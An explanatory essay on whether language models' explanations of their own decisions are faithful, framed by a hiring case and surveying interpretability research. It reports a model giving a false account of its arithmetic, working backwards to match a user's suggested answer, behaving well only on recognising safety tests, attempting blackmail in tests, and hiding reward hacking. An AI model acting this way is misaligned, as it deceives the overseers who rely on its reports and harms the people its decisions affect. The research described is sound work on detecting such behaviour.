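Models can do more and more without writing out their reasoning. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) tested models this way on over 30,000 questions. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person just over three minutes. That task length has doubled roughly every year for six years, and Gould and Ward's median forecast is that it could exceed seven minutes by 2028. A recruiter may well spend less than three minutes on an application, so a model could settle on a recommendation before writing any reasons, and those reasons might have little to do with how it decided. On a task that would take a person several hours, a model probably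 still has to write out its reasoning, which should therefore reveal more about how it reached its answer.

Some researchers argue that even unfaithful reasoning is useful for monitoring. A company that watches its models for bad behaviour needs only enough signs of trouble to investigate, not a complete account of each answer. If a model writes "the area manager is not keen, so I will reject her", a monitor can catch it, so companies have good reason to keep and read the reasoning. But Ana needs the reason for one decision, and if the note doesn't appear in her model's reasoning, she can't conclude that it had no effect.

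### Finding features inside a model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to avoid this problem by studying the model's calculations instead of its explanations of itself. They can see every number inside a model they have access to, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

Most units in a large language model respond to many unrelated things, so looking for a unit that responds to only one concept, such as cats, usually fails. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains this with three units. Units 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Unit 1 then responds to both cats and chairs, so nobody could tell what it means by watching it alone. With 100 units there are 4,950 such pairs, so a model can represent far more concepts than it has units.

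A *feature* is a pattern of activity that stands for something, like the pairs in this example. One tool for finding features is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that tries to rebuild the model's activity from a large stock of patterns:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of numbers at one point in the model, each d is a pattern, and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. Training adjusts the patterns to make this total as small as possible:

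(difference between x and the rebuilt version)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part rewards accuracy, and the second penalises using many patterns at once, so only a few are active for any given text. Researchers then read the texts that activate a pattern and label the pattern.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that the company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken features. When they amplified one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a label alone because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

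### Attribution graphs

A list of features does not explain an answer, because it leaves out how they interact. An *attribution graph* is a map of how the features active for one prompt lead to one output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made such maps for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic had released in October 2024:

1. They trained a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million features that people can try to interpret.
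2. They ran it on a prompt and calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the next token. Extra entries in the map marked whatever the substitute failed to reproduce.
3. They removed features with little effect and grouped those with similar meanings.
4. They returned to the original model, suppressed or swapped features, and checked whether the output changed as the map predicted.

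For example, they asked the model to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The map showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore worked out the state as an intermediate step, although the map also contained a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

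### How a model adds 36 and 59

The clearest test of self-explanation is a sum. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found, it does two things in parallel:

- *A rough estimate.* Some features respond to a number near 36 and others to a number near 60. Together they activate a feature for a total near 92.
- *An exact last digit.* Other features respond to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. Together they activate a feature for a total ending in 5, as if the model had looked this up in a memorised table.

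The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is the model's answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the map showed a very different process. The researchers made another map for this longer conversation and found the same features.

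Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but separately learned to do them through many small changes to its weights. Its reply justifies the answer, since anyone who follows it will see that 95 is correct, but it is false as an account of how the model got there. This does no harm in arithmetic, because people can check the answer. But nobody can check Ana's recommendation this way, and a model trained on thousands of rejection letters can easily imitate a respectable reason for turning someone down.

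Maps can sometimes expose this kind of invention. In another experiment, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it could not work out the cosine directly. The user mentioned having already got 4 as the final answer. The map showed that the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and then presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the model's reasoning changed to fit it. On an easier problem, the model correctly calculated the square root of 64 despite wrong suggestions. A reader who saw only the two written solutions would have had trouble telling which one matched the model's actual calculation.

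### How often the maps help

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they acknowledged that even these capture only a small part of what the model did. The maps describe the substitute model, which imitates the original imperfectly, and they leave out how the model decides which earlier words to draw on. In the cosine example, the map could not show why the model used the user's suggestion. Anthropic has since begun to fill this gap.

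The figure of one quarter is the researchers' own estimate and depends on what they found satisfactory. It is not an error rate, and it doesn't mean that a quarter of all decisions are explainable. Many of their prompts were short and had a clear answer, such as a capital city or a sum. A recommendation based on a 2,000-token application would probably be harder to explain.

The work is also slow. A trained person can spot the main steps in a map within ten minutes but usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture, plus time for checks. Each map covers a single token, such as "Austin", while a rejection might be a hundred tokens long.

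### Amodei's case for understanding models

Amodei argues that understanding AI models is urgent and that researchers can succeed. Developers do not design a model's inner workings, so they cannot reliably predict what it will do. External tests are not enough, since a deceptive model could behave well while people are watching. Features and maps show that researchers can decipher at least some of what happens inside. Amodei therefore expected researchers to have, within five to ten years, something like an MRI scan for AI that could diagnose problems even in very advanced models. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

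The essay describes a trial in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but the investigating teams knew there was a flaw to find.

Amodei also wrote that because these models are opaque, they can't legally be used in some areas, such as assessing mortgages, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions. Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial advantage in such industries, so it has an interest in being optimistic. Its own researchers were more guarded a month before the essay, when Lindsey and colleagues warned against exaggerating how ready their method was for safety audits, because it would very likely miss important parts of a model's reasoning.

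### Google DeepMind's disappointment

Researchers at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues there then tried using them to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message that the detector had not seen in training. They compared sparse autoencoders with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers that researchers train on labelled examples. The probe is about as simple as such a tool can be, but it did better, so the team reduced its basic research on sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting misleading correlations in data.

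In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues published a more direct test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They created artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew what a perfect tool would find. Sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of these features. Real models may differ from artificial data, but nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against.

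In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025), who leads DeepMind's team, said that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations when researchers have no idea what is going on, but that simpler tools work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. The ability to suggest explanations helps engineers look for faults, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a particular note affected a particular decision.

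*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out the team's new approach, which is to pick a specific safety problem and measure whether their methods help to solve it, rather than try to reverse-engineer a whole model. Nanda's favourite example came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had behaved perfectly in safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers recorded its internal activity for a prompt about being tested and another about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference from the model's activity. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could study its behaviour again without having to understand most of the model.

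One reader who commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the change of course, arguing that scientists can almost never predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to make such predictions. This argument fairly supports funding ambitious research, but it gives a bank or an employer no reason to rely on results that researchers have not yet produced.

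### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

Anthropic has kept pursuing the more ambitious aim. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues described a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word that the model is ready to use but may never write. They called the set the J-space, after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each internal value changes slightly.

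The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes several experiments. In one, the model had to work out how many legs an animal has while "spider" was active in the J-space. When the researchers swapped in "ant", its answer changed from 8 to 6. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read invented emails that gave it an opportunity to blackmail a supervisor. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before it wrote anything. When the researchers switched these patterns off, it attempted blackmail in some runs, so its good behaviour had partly depended on recognising that the situation wasn't real.

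This work makes self-explanation look somewhat more promising than the addition example does. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude can report what is in its J-space when asked, but is less able to report on the rest of its processing. A model's account of itself can therefore be partly true, but a recruiter reading it cannot tell which part. The Decoder also reports that when researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude could still classify sentences and answer simple questions, but could no longer draw conclusions in several steps. If sorting applications resembles classifying sentences, a model could do much of it outside the J-space, in processing it is less able to report on.

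DeepMind's team still prefers simple tools that pass practical tests. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that probes are boring but work, and that safety needs a portfolio of methods. DeepMind and Anthropic now have more in common than their public statements suggest, since Anthropic also uses its methods to investigate specific problems, such as the blackmail test. They differ mainly over whether a fairly complete understanding of a model is a realistic goal. The evidence so far supports DeepMind's caution. The J-space experiments revealed particular facts about particular models, which is far from reliably detecting most problems, and Anthropic's 2027 target is close.

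### Whether banks use these methods

Banks have an interest in explaining language models, since American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) examined possible applications in financial services. *Beyond the Black Box*, by two Barclays analysts, Tatsat and Shater (2025), presented what they believed was the first application in finance, although the 2024 paper preceded it. They experimented with trading strategies, sentiment analysis, and detecting bias and invented facts. They described mechanistic interpretability as "not yet widely adopted".

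Barclays' interest has continued. Ariye Shater, a managing director at the bank, heads its work on AI for risk management, according to a profile in the trade publication Risk.net, *Ariye Shater*. In September 2026, Risk.net published a technical paper by Tatsat and Shater (2026), also called *Beyond the black box*. A month later, in the podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), they discussed using the approach to monitor AI. The trade press has also noticed Anthropic's research. Cao (2026), in *Anthropic cracks Claude's black box open. Banks may benefit*, suggested that the J-space could matter for how banks govern their models.

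Barclays analysts have researched mechanistic interpretability, but there is no clear public evidence that Barclays or any other regulated firm uses it to explain decisions about its customers. The applications the analysts chose are mostly internal. A bank that checks whether a model is biased or inventing facts may protect its customers, but the check doesn't give a customer a reason for a refusal. In 2019, the Partnership's interview study found the same pattern with older methods, which mainly served engineers.

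### What a researcher can learn

Researchers at a company that builds models benefit most from this work, because they have full access and can test what they find by experiment. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to keep quiet about doing so. One such flaw was a preference for poems that ended with a verse about the poem itself. A feature connected with these flaws was active in all 100 test texts when they were laid out as conversations, but in only one when they were not. Suppressing this and related features cut the chance that the model would begin such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

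Interviewing the model would not have revealed this reliably, because its training had penalised it for mentioning the flaws. But the researchers already knew what the model had learned. Finding a hidden goal that nobody planted is much harder, and a failed search is only weak evidence that no such goal exists.

### What an employer can do

The supermarket can't use attribution graphs to explain how its language model handled each application. It probably rents the model from another company and can't see its internal workings. Even if it had access, graphing 10,000 applications at an hour and a half each would take 15,000 hours, and most of the graphs might not explain anything.

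The supermarket can still change the input and see what happens, a simpler test that works for any opaque model. Language models often choose partly at random among likely words, so the supermarket would have to repeat the test many times, perhaps running Ana's application 50 times with the note and 50 times without it. If the model recommends rejection 44 times with the note and nine times without, the note clearly matters, whatever the model wrote about her experience. The supermarket needs to use the version of the model that assessed Ana, which the supplier may since have replaced.

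As before, this test works only if somebody suspects the note. A model's own explanation can help if the recruiter treats it as a list of possible reasons to test. If the area manager comes up in the model's reasoning, the recruiter can remove the remark and run the test. If the stated reason is a lack of experience, the recruiter can add two years of experience and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

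The supermarket could also use the language model only to extract facts from each application, such as dates, qualifications and posts held, and let a short list of rules make the decision. People would still be unable to follow how the model read the text, but Ana could check each extracted fact, and the rules would show how the supermarket used them. The supermarket would lose whatever else the model could learn from the application. An employer who thinks that loss is too great should be able to show that the model picks better staff when it judges the whole application.

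### What an applicant gets

None of this research has yet produced a tool that people like Ana can use. She is likely to receive a fluent paragraph that the model wrote about itself, and she may find it more convincing than a list of percentages. That makes the paragraph riskier, because a plausible argument can persuade people even when it is wrong, as Bansal and colleagues showed in an experiment with logic questions.

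If the GDPR entitles Ana to an explanation, an employer cannot safely send her such a paragraph without testing it, because it may not describe how the model used her data.

The paragraph may still help Ana if it contains a fact she can check. If the model wrote that she had never managed anyone, she could point to the two years she spent running the evening shift. But the model's account doesn't mention the accident in her file, so she would not learn of it this way. To find it, she would need to see everything the model had read about her, including the note that belongs to someone else.
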